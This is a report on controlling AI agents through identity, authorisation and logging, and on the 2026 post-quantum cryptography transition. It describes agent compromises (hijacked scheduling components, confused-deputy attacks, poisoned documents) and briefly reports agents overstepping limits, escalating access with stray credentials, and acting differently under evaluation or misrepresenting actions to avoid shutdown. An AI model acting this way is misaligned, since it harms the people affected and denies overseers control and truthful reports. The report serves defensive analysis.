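# Designing AI control infrastructure to withstand future jumps in capability

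## What governing AI agents depends on, and what a jump in capability changes

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, or together with other agents, to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and buy goods. Each use raises the questions of which agent is acting, who sent it, what it may do and how people can stop it. Employers settled similar questions for human staff long ago. Control infrastructure is the technical and institutional means by which people identify, authorise, observe, restrict and stop agents. It includes identities, permissions, logs and revocation, along with the tests and release rules that developers apply before an agent reaches the public.

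The designer of a safeguard works from an adversary model, an explicit list of assumptions about what an attacker can do, which can go out of date. A capability jump is an increase in what an adversary can do that is large and fast compared with the time people need to replace a safeguard, so whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the safeguard. A company can change a leaked password in an afternoon, but replacing a signing algorithm inside hardware that customers already own may take many years, so the same advance by attackers would do far more damage in the second case.

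The one long, well-documented case of people replacing safeguards before a stronger adversary arrives is the worldwide changeover of public-key cryptography. The prospect of quantum computers prompted it, and AI's discoveries in cryptanalysis made it more urgent during 2026. Control infrastructure for agents relies on the same cryptography, including for ordinary purchases.

### One purchase, step by step

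Suppose a pump manufacturer has an AI agent that buys parts and can spend up to €10,000 per order without asking anyone. When stocks of a bearing run low, the agent contacts a supplier's sales agent to order 400 of them at €20 each.

The supplier has to establish whose agent is contacting it. The purchasing agent presents a certificate, a file that ties a cryptographic key to a name, in this case the name of an agent belonging to the manufacturer. To trust the certificate, the supplier has to rely on the issuer having checked the manufacturer's identity and on nobody else holding the agent's private key.

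Identity alone doesn't give the agent the right to spend money. For that, it sends a token, a digital permit from the manufacturer's authorisation server that is valid for orders from this supplier, up to €10,000, until six o'clock tonight. The manufacturer uses the token to delegate a limited part of its own authority to the agent. The token's reliability depends on the server that issues it and the person who chose the limits.

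The two agents communicate over an encrypted channel, which prevents others from reading or altering the traffic but does not protect either agent from the other. The purchasing agent also signs the order so that the supplier can later prove, in court if necessary, that it came from a holder of the agent's key. Both companies log the transaction, which helps only if the agents cannot edit the log and somebody reads it in time. If the manufacturer discovers that an intruder has been steering its agent, it revokes the certificate and the token. This works only if someone notices the intrusion and the supplier's software checks for revocations before accepting an order. Short-lived permits reduce this dependence because they expire without anyone having to revoke them.

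Few of these measures are unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends nearly all of them. Every agent should have its own keys or certificates, both ends of every connection should authenticate themselves, and agents should run in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an €8,000 order is already hard to reconcile with that advice.

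### The cryptography underneath

The certificate, the permit, the channel and the signed order usually depend on public-key cryptography. Each party holds two related numbers, a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the party keeps secret.

A key exchange lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. In the Diffie–Hellman method, both sides start from two public numbers, such as 5 and 23. The purchasing agent picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The sales agent picks 15, does the same and sends 19. The purchasing agent then raises 19 to the 6th power, the sales agent raises 8 to the 15th, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not 6, 15 or 2. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and the two sides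 turn the shared result into the key for a fast conventional cipher, which encrypts the rest of the conversation.

A digital signature lets anyone check who produced a message. In the RSA scheme, the signer multiplies two secret prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes the product, 55, together with a second number, 3. Knowing the primes, the signer can work out a private number, 27. To sign the message "2", the signer raises 2 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 18. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 18 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

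A certificate is a signed statement of who owns a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key is already in everyone's software, signs a statement such as "public key 55 belongs to the pump manufacturer". The manufacturer can then sign a similar statement for its purchasing agent. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a proposed governance system for agents, uses this arrangement to trace each agent's identity to an owner. The authority's key is a root of trust, meaning that every other check in the system relies on the authority being honest.

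A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, turns "400 bearings" into 256 bits, and "401 bearings" into 256 bits with no visible relation to the first set. Nobody should be able to find an input that matches a given fingerprint, or two inputs that share one. A company can therefore include in each log entry the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an entry has to rewrite every later one to hide the change. If the company also gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider, even a complete rewrite would be detectable. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one remains. About twenty fingerprints are then enough to prove that a record is one of a million.

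Nobody has proved any of this secure without relying on unproved assumptions. Anyone who factors 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the secret 27 and sign orders in the manufacturer's name. For a product of 600 digits, nobody has published a factoring method that would finish in a useful time on an ordinary computer, and RSA rests on the belief that no such method exists. An unproved belief that a mathematical problem can't be solved fast enough to break a scheme is called a hardness assumption. Diffie–Hellman rests on a similar one, about recovering the secret 6 from the public 8. A large enough quantum computer would break both schemes. Hash functions also need hardness assumptions, though they have much less algebraic structure for an attacker to exploit.

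### Agent infrastructure in late 2026

Real deployments are patchier than the pump manufacturer's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, so that the records cannot show whether a person or a program acted. Other agents use API keys, fixed strings of characters that open a service to whoever holds them. Ordinary access tokens have the same weakness because they are bearer tokens, which anyone who steals them can use. The number of machine identities makes this worse. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine identities to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1.

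Better tools exist, and most predate agents. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. OAuth is a standard that lets one application obtain limited access to another without the user's password. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the holder of a token to prove that it also has a matching private key, so a thief can't use the token alone. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them at every handover. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks can handle simple agents, but lists delegated authority for highly autonomous agents as an unsolved problem.

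The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is one of two newer protocols that connect agents to outside systems. It standardises how an agent reaches tools and data, such as the manufacturer's stock database. The March revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added an authorisation framework built on OAuth. The June revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required an agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain tokens that work on other servers. The July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions and the opening handshake. Each request now carries its own protocol version and list of capabilities, and the software should identify itself every time. This suits a company that wants to check permissions at every request, although a program's description of itself is not proof of its identity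 unless a credential backs it.

The purchasing agent and the sales agent communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file listing what it can do and how others must authenticate to it, which other agents use to decide whether to delegate a task. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that these delegations carry real authority across company borders without a verifiable record of who is accountable. Avizheh and colleagues add that neither MCP nor A2A enforces an owner's policy while agents interact, so the manufacturer has to build or buy its own way to enforce its €10,000 limit. Vendors have begun to sell such enforcement layers. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines software controls on a running agent with optional monitoring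 in hardware.

Agents also need a registry, which lets them find one another and gives owners a list of the agents they have. Some designs keep one central registry, while others, such as AGNTCY's, spread it over many operators. Unless someone checks it against the agents that are running, a registry soon lists agents that no longer exist and omits some that do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to make this check regularly and to refuse any agent or key missing from the registry.

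Government standards for agent identity are unfinished. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens in September, and on 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agents. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

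*Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also notes that the NIST project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds may. This gap matters for the bearing order because each company in the purchase is dealing with an external agent, and a new supplier's agent may well come from an untrusted source.

### Which parts still use classical algorithms

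RSA, Diffie–Hellman and their elliptic-curve relatives, which do similar work with shorter keys, are the classical public-key algorithms. Post-quantum cryptography consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones. Agent infrastructure mostly inherits whatever the surrounding internet uses, which gives roughly this picture:

| Part of the purchase | What usually does the work | Still classical? |
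|---|---|---|
| Key exchange for the channel | Elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman | Partly; large web companies now add the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM |
| Certificates | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Yes |
| Signed tokens | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, sometimes a keyed hash | Yes, except with a keyed hash |
| API keys | A secret string | No public-key algorithm of their own, but they travel over the channel |
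| Signed orders | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Yes |
| Logs | Hash functions, often with a signature on the newest entry | Only the signature |
| Revocation notices | The issuer's signature | Yes |

Signatures therefore lag behind, and almost every method of establishing who an agent is and who sent it depends on one. Systems designed specifically for agents are not necessarily better. Avizheh and colleagues observe that SAGA, an earlier governance system and their main point of comparison, also uses classical public-key algorithms.

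### Three ways for a safeguard to fail

The mathematics that secures certificates can break. If someone found a quick way to factor the large numbers behind RSA, they could compute the certificate authority's private key from its public key, issue themselves a certificate in the manufacturer's name and order whatever they liked. Everyone who relies on RSA would be exposed at the same moment, even though no employee had made a mistake and no server had been broken into. Revoking the false certificate would not help, because the forger could also sign a notice that it is valid. Everyone would have to switch to a different algorithm.

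Implementations fail far more often than the mathematics behind them. NIST attributes numerous substantial security incidents to lost or misused long-lived tokens, and finds keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Subtler flaws do the same damage. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an AI customer support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component can use that outdated result to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Each such flaw can be fixed where it occurs, but a stronger adversary finds more of them sooner, so defenders have to fix them faster.

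A safeguard can also work as designed and no longer limit harm. The agencies' guidance gives an example, similar to the bearing order, of what security engineers call a confused deputy. A company gives its procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

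The agencies blame excessive privileges and weak identity controls. Fixing these would have reduced the pump manufacturer's losses but not removed the problem. Forty orders of €9,900 each stay within the company's limit and together cost it €396,000. The limit made sense for a buyer who places a few orders a day. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that no single authorisation was meant to cover. Human approval also becomes less effective as requests multiply. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who face too many requests from an agent click "allow" by reflex. The log still records a human decision, but it no longer shows that anyone considered the request.

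These categories of failure overlap. The stored permission, for example, could equally well be called bad design or bad implementation. The distinction matters mainly because the failures need different repairs. Tighter limits won't stop someone from forging a certificate, and new algorithms won't help a company whose agent ruins it while spending within its limits.

### Who the adversary might be

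Criminals and other outside attackers gain from AI directly. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that speed up reconnaissance, the exploitation of software flaws and the deception of employees. It also notes that most current controls are designed for AI systems that are short-lived, narrow or under human supervision. An attacker targeting the pump manufacturer would most likely steal a key or hijack the agent through a poisoned document, because breaking the cryptography would be harder.

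States can do all of that with more money and patience. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, the espionage groups Silk Typhoon and Salt Typhoon already use poorly governed machine credentials as a main route into critical infrastructure. States are also the most likely to have a mathematical break and keep it secret. British intelligence had an equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before academics invented the scheme, and did not reveal it until 1997. An adversary model that includes only published attacks may therefore already be out of date for states.

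The governed agent itself can also cause trouble without being malicious. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted window and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The joint guidance from May also warns of agents that behave differently under evaluation or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. NIST adds that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or using credentials that others have left behind. The supplier's checks would correctly pass such an agent, because its key and permit are genuine.

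Any of these adversaries may become much stronger in less time than it takes to replace a safeguard. One view is that designers of control infrastructure should prepare for this by making every safeguard replaceable, because nobody can tell in advance which will fail. Another is that they should build now against adversaries far stronger than today's, because some failures will come too suddenly, or affect too much of the past, for replacement to help. A third is that developers and regulators should measure what AI systems can do, and use the results to decide how strong the safeguards must be and whether to release a system.

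## The post-quantum transition from 1994 to December 2026

In 1994 the young commercial internet relied mostly on RSA for public-key cryptography. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) traces confidence in RSA to about 350 years of work on factoring, during which nobody had found a fast method. Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, described one in 1994, but it needed a quantum computer, a machine that stores and processes information in quantum states. Nobody had built a useful quantum computer. Governments took about twenty years to start looking for replacements, and the transition is still under way.

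### A fast way to factor

Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, choose a smaller number that shares no factor with it, say 7, divide each power of 7 by 15 and keep the remainder. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. The pattern repeats every four steps, so its period is 4. The factors follow from the period:

1. The fourth power of 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so 7⁴ − 1, which is 2,400, is a multiple of 15.
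2. Because the period is even, 7⁴ − 1 splits into (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
3. 15 divides 48 × 50 but divides neither 48 nor 50 alone, so each of them must contain one of its prime factors.
4. Euclid's method for finding common divisors, which is quick even for enormous numbers, gives 3 for 15 and 48, and 5 for 15 and 50.

Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 14 modulo 15 have period 2, which gives 13 × 15, but 15 is the number being factored. For a product of two odd primes, at least half of the starting numbers work, so an attacker can try another.

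The hard part is finding the period. For a 600-digit RSA number, the period is usually hundreds of digits long, and no published method finds it quickly on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can put its memory into a superposition, a combination of many values at once, and compute the remainders for all the exponents in one pass. Reading the memory at that point would return a single random remainder, which doesn't reveal the period. Shor's algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions of different exponents cancel out except at values that fit the period. With exponents from 0 to 255 and a period of 4, the machine returns 0, 64, 128 or 192 with equal probability. A reading of 64 gives 64/256, or 1/4, whose denominator is the period, and a reading of 192 gives 3/4, which has the same denominator. Readings of 0 and 128 don't give the period, but the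 attacker can detect this with a quick check and run the machine again.

The work needed to factor a number on a quantum computer grows roughly with the cube of the number's length. Doubling the length of an RSA key therefore only makes the attack take about eight times as much work, so longer keys are no real defence.

The same technique breaks Diffie–Hellman. In the bearing order, 5⁶ left a remainder of 8 after division by 23, and the 6 was secret. An eavesdropper who knows 5, 8 and 23 can study the remainders of 5ˣ × 8ʸ. The remainder repeats whenever x rises by 6 and y falls by 1, because the extra 5⁶ makes up for the missing 8. Finding the size of that step reveals the secret. Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplication with a rule that combines two points on a curve into a third, but the same kind of repetition remains, so the technique breaks it too. Its short keys become a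 drawback, because a smaller quantum computer can break them.

Hash functions and symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, have no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on them is the search algorithm that Lov Grover, also at Bell Labs, published in 1996. It finds one item among N possibilities in about √N steps. AES-128, the most common symmetric cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, which Grover's algorithm could search in about 2⁶⁴ steps, nearly all of them one after another. AES-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is too many to be feasible. In 1997 Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can search faster when the problem has no structure. Longer keys and hash outputs therefore restore the security margin that symmetric ciphers and hashes lose to quantum search.

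For years this made little difference to official advice. In 2005, eleven years after Shor's discovery, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which his algorithm also breaks. A decade later, as SMBlog recounts, the agency told those who hadn't yet switched not to spend much on doing so. It had become more worried about future quantum computers and wanted organisations to save their money for algorithms that had not yet been standardised. Nobody had published a quick way to break the curves on existing computers.

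### The competition for replacements

In December 2016 NIST publicly invited cryptographers to submit post-quantum algorithms and to attack one another's. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 for the first round. A scheme was meant to earn trust by surviving attempts to break it, and many did not survive. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, says every round of evaluation removed at least one algorithm because of newly found flaws (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*).

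Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, hid its private key in a system of quadratic equations. It was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a key of the smallest size in a weekend. SIKE, a key-exchange scheme with short keys, used secret paths between elliptic curves. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack combined extra points that SIKE's users had to publish with a 1997 theorem that most cryptographers did not know.

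Neither attack needed a quantum computer. Both schemes had looked sound to specialists for more than a decade, so surviving that long is only limited evidence that a scheme is secure. The breaks were also evidence in favour of the process, because they came before governments had told anyone to rely on the schemes.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signatures. SLH-DSA is also for signatures, but it relies only on hash functions and its signatures are much larger. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, a key-agreement scheme with a different mathematical basis, as a backup for ML-KEM.

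ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret is the pair 3 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The owner publishes two approximate equations. In the first, 4 times the first number plus 9 times the second is given as 7, though the exact result is 6. In the second, 11 times the first plus 2 times the second is given as 8, though the exact result is 9. School algebra would recover the pair from exact equations, but here each step makes the errors larger, and with hundreds of unknowns they become too large for the answer to be recovered this way. Solving the equations amounts to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

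An unstructured lattice scheme chooses every coefficient at random. A structured one chooses a row of coefficients at random and derives the next row by moving each number along one place and changing the sign of the number that wraps round, so that 4, 9 becomes −9, 4. With 256 unknowns, the structured scheme needs 256 random numbers instead of 65,536. The smallest public key in ML-KEM, a structured scheme, is 800 bytes, while the smallest in FrodoKEM, an unstructured one, is 9,616. NIST chose the structured kind, which seemed at the time to sacrifice almost no security. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the extra structure, so both kinds are equally hard to break with them.

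### The official deadlines

Governments then had to say how long people could keep using the old algorithms. The NSA went first with its CNSA 2.0 rules of 2022, which cover national security systems (those that carry classified and military information) and permit only the largest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. The next deadline under those rules is 1 January 2027 and applies to new purchases (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a slower, three-stage timeline in March 2025.

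In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which set post-quantum deadlines for US federal agencies. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadlines for high-value assets and high-impact systems, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives the 2035 deadline for the rest.

| Who set the date | What has to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
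| NSA (CNSA 2.0) | New purchases for national security systems comply | 1 January 2027 |
| NCSC | Organisations know where they use old algorithms and have a plan | 2028 |
| Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft | Their own migration is complete | 2029 |
| Executive Order 14412 | High-value federal systems use post-quantum key exchange | End of 2030 |
| Executive Order 14412 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
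| NCSC | The highest-priority systems have migrated | 2031 |
| Executive Order 14412, NCSC | Everything else has migrated | 2035 |

Key exchange comes before signatures in the transition because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts the old algorithm by the time it is forged.

NIST's own schedule followed in October. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) set out which standards replace which. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the smaller RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2030. As Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the final version deprecates all approved sizes after that year. Agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm at their own risk. Coker quotes NIST's warning that the federal deadlines "leave little margin".

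All these dates were based on guesses about when someone would build a large quantum computer, and on the assumption that until then, attacks on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography using ordinary computers would keep improving only slowly.

### AI and cryptanalysis, July to October 2026

AI's first notable contribution was a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK had entered a second NIST contest, opened in 2022 to find more signature schemes, and had passed two rounds and two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing at list prices. The person supervising the model was not an expert in lattices.

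Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but had not settled whether an attacker could find one. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible, but another found the symmetry. The work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small test size, fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack. But HAWK's appeal was mostly its compactness, and it would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security.

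The second July result concerned AES-128, which scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Claude sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, mainly by removing a guess among 256 values. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so it has no practical use even against the weakened cipher. In early runs, Claude reported that a cipher this well studied had nothing easy left to find, and a researcher had to tell it to keep looking. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

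The HAWK result is the more important of the two because HAWK's weakness could have ended up in a standard, and anyone can confirm the attack by running it on the small size. The AES result fits the older pattern of symmetric ciphers slowly losing security margin. Anthropic did report a practical attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovers a key within an hour on a desktop computer, but it works on only 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, so the full cipher remains unbroken, as with AES.

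In September, people working with AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The record rose from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896. The agents had adapted existing software, so this was good engineering but did not change the general belief about how hard factoring is. RSA keys in current use normally have at least 2,048 bits.

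A bigger surprise came in October, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had formulated the hypothesis in 1999, and most specialists believed it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis holds that cleverer methods can shrink the base of that exponential, but that the number of steps still grows exponentially with n. The refutation showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than n.

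No deployed scheme had relied directly on the hypothesis, but its refutation soon affected cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. A gain that small may show up only at sizes that nobody uses. Still, researchers who had considered the structure in ML-KEM and ML-DSA harmless now had a reason to re-examine it.

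### The lattice result of 30 November

A month later Anthropic published a collection of papers on lattices, produced with help from its unreleased models. The most prominent gives a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, had seen the papers two weeks earlier and published its assessment the same day they came out.

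Quasi-polynomial growth lies between polynomial growth, such as n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. The number of steps in the new algorithm is n raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of n, where n is the degree, the length of the row that a structured scheme shifts along. The table compares an attack of this kind with an exponential one. Its constants, one half and 20, are invented to show the shape of the curves, and logarithms are to base 2.

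| Degree n | Exponential attack, 2^(n/2) steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(20 log n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

At small degrees, the new attack is far less effective than the old one. It becomes more effective at some degree above 4,096, and its advantage then grows without limit as the degree increases. A designer who raised the degree to regain security would gain much less from each extra bit of key than cryptographers had believed.

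The deployed standards are at the top of such a table. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by stacking more blocks of that size. The number of blocks is called the rank. The number of operations the new algorithm needs rises steeply with the rank, because the rank also enters the exponent. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of either standard. NIST had asked for the smallest versions to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimated would take around 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. The older attacks would work better against ML-KEM today, but they are also far from feasible.

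The new algorithm casts doubt on the belief that structure does not reduce security. It works because of the shifting rows, and Anthropic found no similar improvement against unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes of either kind, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured ones. Matishak and Martin quote the company's summary that the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

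CIRG advised everyone to continue the transition. Delay would prolong reliance on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group also thought that someone would probably improve the attack soon, and that nobody yet knew whether improvements would make the sizes in use easier to break. It therefore recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that can switch algorithms quickly. It urged standards bodies to approve more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It also asked AI companies to say which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them.

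The next day, Ryan wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that those already using the new algorithms should do nothing for now, because hurriedly changing keys or algorithms was more likely to expose their data than the attack was. That advice was sensible for the lattice result, but a day later the NSA gave a different group a reason to hurry.

### The warnings of December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office repeated this and added that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft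 and Oracle then co-signed OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The two-sentence statement backs the government's call but gives no reasons.

The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timeline. Australia's cyber agency also asked for faster adoption, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

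In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their transition aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also announced a faster schedule for retiring the old algorithms, less than two months after publishing the previous one. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that the statement names no affected algorithm and seems to address only the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures that had caused the alarm.

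For three days, outsiders could not tell whether those disclosures were about the lattice papers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and unrelated to the lattice papers. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, had called the discovery new and valid.

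No one who would know has said which algorithms are weaker, by how much, or whether an attack needs a quantum computer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the discoveries might only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected algorithms or break them completely.

#### Are the short elliptic curves weaker?

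The NSA's guidance tells organisations to look for certain algorithms, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps where post-quantum signatures aren't ready. The most detailed guess about the reason comes from Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who maintains widely used open-source code. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that the curves with 256-bit keys, which secure most web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be no great threat without better quantum machines, and the agencies didn't mention any.

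The list is weaker evidence than it looks. As Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken those algorithms, and the NSA had never approved any of them for national security systems. The NSA could have produced much the same list by restating its old rules. Two other facts fit Valsorda's reading better. The NSA had long discouraged hybrid schemes, which combine two algorithms so that the result is safe as long as either holds, and it now accepts the most widely available one, which suggests haste. Google also announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, the most common 256-bit curve. Johnson reports that Google gave no reason and named no other algorithm. A general worry about quantum computers would have been a reason to drop RSA as well.

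Soghoian collects differing remarks from other well-connected people. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA is affected as well as the curves. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was "broken", but added that cryptographers use this word more loosely than the public does. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority. SMBlog takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. On balance, some weakening of the 256-bit curves seems likely, but an attack that needs few resources seems unlikely, given that agencies and companies all deny an immediate threat. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings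 spark confusion*, likewise found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Markets reacted before details were available. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, whose signatures use a 256-bit curve, fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. The pump manufacturer has a similar exposure. Its purchasing agent may well sign orders with a P-256 key, and the authority that issued the certificate may use one too.

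### Hurrying towards less trusted standards

Within three days, organisations learned that structured lattices deserve less long-term confidence than before and that they should move to structured lattices as fast as they can. These messages are compatible because anyone picking a key-exchange algorithm this month is choosing between ML-KEM, which nobody can come close to breaking, and elliptic curves, which a future quantum computer will break and which may already be weaker than they should be. Organisations that wait for a better standard will still be using elliptic curves in the meantime.

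Valsorda goes further and finds the lattice result reassuring, because leading AI companies have evidently attacked ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found only a purely theoretical algorithm. This is a fair point about the present, but it is much weaker over the working life of the systems that people are about to install, because a failed search in 2026 is only modest evidence that a search in 2030 would also fail. HAWK withstood two years of expert review before an AI model cut its security in half in 60 hours, and that model was already out of date by December.

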